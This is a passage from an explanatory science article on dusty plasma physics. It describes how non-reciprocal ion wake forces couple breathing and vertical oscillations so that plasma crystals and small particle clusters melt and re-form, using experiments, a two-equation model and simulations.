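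The group also measured the waves, because melting alone would not show what caused it. They lit the layer with a laser sheet that was brightest above the particles and filmed it from above. A particle looked brighter as it rose, so one camera could record motion in all three dimensions. At 0.76 pascals and 7 watts, the frequencies of the two waves were well apart. At 5 watts they crossed, and most of the energy was concentrated at the crossing, near 11 cycles per second, where the hybrid mode was predicted to be.

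This is strong evidence for the resonance, but not for the strength of the wakes, because the theoretical curves were calculated with a wake charge times distance of 0.1 particle spacings, below the 0.2 to 0.3 that Röcker's group considers typical. According to *Effect of strong wakes on waves in two-dimensional plasma crystals*, this product determines how fast the instability grows, and the 2010 experiment did not compare the growth rate with theory.

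Other known causes of melting fit less well. Stray particles above or below a crystal can disrupt it, but a side-view camera showed none. Charge fluctuations can disrupt a crystal only at pressures well below 1 pascal. *Wave mode coupling due to plasma wakes in two-dimensional plasma crystals* (Couëdel, Zhdanov and colleagues, 2011) lists further signs of mode coupling, including thresholds and a dependence on direction within the crystal. The 2010 experiment had found both. At 20 watts, for instance, a sparse enough crystal stayed solid even at 0.4 pascals, the lowest pressure the chamber could reach.

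### Clusters that melt without any change in settings

Couëdel's group melted its crystals by changing the power or pressure, and solidified them again by reversing the change. In the 2026 experiments, Shu, Li, Yu and Burton kept the settings, including the voltage, constant and did not shake the particles. They trapped clusters of nearly identical spheres in argon, with two or three spheres at 0.9 pascals, seven at 1.0 and 18 at 0.5. Each cluster spent some of the time as an orderly crystal that turned slowly in the swirling ion flow. At irregular intervals it broke up into fast, disordered motion, and later it re-formed.

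The three-particle cluster was the simplest in which to follow this in detail. The group subtracted its steady rotation and used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find which movements tended to occur together. Three particles have nine independent ways to move. The important ones were the breathing mode, in which the triangle expands and shrinks, and a vertical mode, in which the particles rise and fall together. The breathing mode had a frequency of 7.42 per second, and the vertical mode had a frequency of 14.57 per second, 1.96 times as high.

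When the vertical motion has about twice the frequency of the breathing, it can amplify the breathing through parametric resonance, much as a child pumps a swing by standing up and squatting twice in each swing. A particle gains negative charge as it sinks into the sheath, so the particles repel one another more strongly when the cluster is low. The stiffness of the breathing mode therefore rises and falls with height, and at this frequency the changing stiffness feeds energy into the breathing.

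The pumping has to overcome drag, which has a rate of about 1 per second at a gas pressure of 0.9 pascals. At the measured frequencies, the stiffness has to vary by about 9% either way for the breathing to grow. In the group's simulation, a particle that sinks by 0.1 millimetres gains about 7% in charge, and the repulsion between two such particles rises by 14%. Vertical motion of this size is plausible because the real clusters bobbed spontaneously by up to about half a millimetre, roughly a hundred times what collisions with gas atoms would cause. The group suspects that fluctuations in the plasma or a delay in the particles' charging caused the bobbing, but did not establish which.

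Parametric resonance usually limits its own growth. As the breathing motion grows, its frequency shifts away from half the vertical frequency, so the pushes arrive at the wrong time. In the experiments, however, the breathing and vertical motions grew together until the cluster melted.

### The feedback loop

Shu and colleagues attribute the joint growth to the unbalanced vertical force from the ion wakes. When the triangle shrinks, each particle moves closer to its neighbours' wakes, which pull it down harder. When the triangle expands, the pull weakens and the cluster rises. The breathing drives the vertical motion, which feeds energy back into the breathing.

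The wake's pull strengthens more when the particles move closer together than it weakens when they move farther apart by the same amount. In the earlier worked example, the pull is 2.0 units at a separation of 0.30 millimetres. It rises by about 0.56 units when the particles are 10% closer and falls by only 0.41 when they are 10% farther apart. This unevenness adds a component to the force that repeats twice per breath, close to the vertical mode's natural frequency. This component drives the mode more efficiently than a force that repeats once per breath, at only half the natural frequency.

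The group reduced the mechanism to two equations. With *x*₁ for the breathing displacement and *x*₂ for the vertical one, they are

ẍ₁ + ω₁²(1 + δx₂)x₁ + γẋ₁ = 0

ẍ₂ + ω₂²x₂ + γẋ₂ = a cos(ω₂t) + f₁x₁ + f₂x₁²

δ measures how strongly the cluster's height affects the breathing. The term with *a* represents whatever makes the cluster bob. The last two terms describe the change in the wakes' pull, and they would vanish if the forces were reciprocal. The *f*₁ term repeats once per breath, while the *f*₂ term contains a component that repeats twice per breath, because squaring an oscillation doubles its frequency.

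Without the wake terms, a small breathing motion grows at a fixed rate *g*₀, which was 0.525 per second in the group's example. With them, the rate is approximately

g = g₀ + δω₁f₂A² / [16ω₂(2g₀ + γ/2)]

where *A* is the amplitude of the breathing. The second term quadruples when the amplitude doubles, so the growth keeps accelerating. Shu and colleagues made a simplification to derive this formula, but a direct numerical solution of the two equations agreed with it very well.

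Melting stops the energy pumping because the particles no longer move in and out together. Drag then removes energy until the cluster can crystallize again.

### Simulations with and without wakes

Nobody can remove the ion wakes from a real sheath and leave everything else unchanged, so the group removed them in a simulation. The simulation represented each wake as a cloud of positive charge 0.135 millimetres below the particle. Three spheres with diameters within 1% of one another moved in a model of the trap, and random vertical kicks made them bob.

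With a wake charge of 40% of the particle's charge, the simulated cluster melted much as the real one did. Its breathing and vertical frequencies were 7.28 and 14.95 per second. The group also calculated the total work done by each part of the force. The non-reciprocal part added energy steadily, while the reciprocal part alternately added and removed energy, with only a small net gain as the breathing grew.

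Setting the wake charge to zero made all the forces between particles reciprocal. The cluster could still melt, but only with unrealistically strong random kicks, which made it bob more than the real cluster did. The group compared how often each cluster flipped into its mirror image, which happens repeatedly while it is melted. A simulation with a wake charge of 30% came close to the experimental rate at a noise strength of 0.15. Without wakes, even a noise strength of 0.25 left the rate well below the experimental one.

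In the simulation without wakes, at a noise strength of 0.25, the particles' velocities had the bell-shaped distribution of an ordinary gas, with a kinetic temperature of about 5 million kelvin. With wakes and a noise strength of 0.15, the average kinetic energy was similar, but it came in bursts separated by quiet periods. Without wakes, a noise strength of 0.15 produced a kinetic temperature of only about 2 million kelvin, so the one-sided forces nearly tripled the average energy.

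The clearest sign of one-sided forces in the experiment is a second peak in the spectrum of the cluster's vertical motion. It lies near half the vertical frequency, where the breathing mode is, and shows that the breathing moves the cluster's centre of mass up and down. The peak also appears in the simulation with wakes, but not without them. Constant reciprocal forces between the particles could not produce it, since they can't move the centre of mass.

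The peak does not prove that the wakes pull as the simulation assumes. A neighbour that slightly reduced a particle's charge would reduce the lift on it, and the cluster would sink as it shrank. The simulation leaves out this effect, which would be another way for the plasma to make the forces one-sided.

The experiment therefore shows that clusters melt and re-form at fixed settings, that breathing and vertical motion grow together, and that their frequencies are in a ratio close to 1:2. The size of the wake's pull and the energy it supplies come only from the simulation. The group used a wake charge of 40% with weak noise in one comparison and 30% with stronger noise in another, so the melting does not determine either number. The vertical effect of the assumed wakes is at least reasonable, because multiplying the charge (as a fraction) by the distance gives 0.04 to 0.05 millimetres, near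 the lower end of the range Banka and colleagues calculated.

### Larger clusters

The 18-particle cluster also melted and re-formed. Its experiment had the lowest pressure of the four, so drag removed energy only about half as fast as in the others. Shu and colleagues report that breathing and vertical motion were coupled in every experiment in which a cluster melted. The feedback loop depends on breathing, in which all the particles move in and out in unison. In the conference abstract *Intermittent dynamics in rotating Coulomb clusters*, Shu, Yu and colleagues reported that clusters of fewer than 20 particles often melt when breathing begins, if they have a breathing mode at all, but that larger clusters can melt without it. Wakes could still supply the energy through other modes, but the three-particle simulations do not test this.

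Li and Burton report in *Characterizing a Nonreciprocal Active Fluid using 3D Laser Sheet Tomography* that dust particles in larger groups become more active when they are close together, whereas most collections of particles jam and slow down as they become denser. The crowded dust particles spread out faster, make large jumps more often, and vary more in number from one region to another. This would be expected if the particles take energy from the plasma through their interactions, because a particle far from all the others has no neighbour's wake to pull on it.
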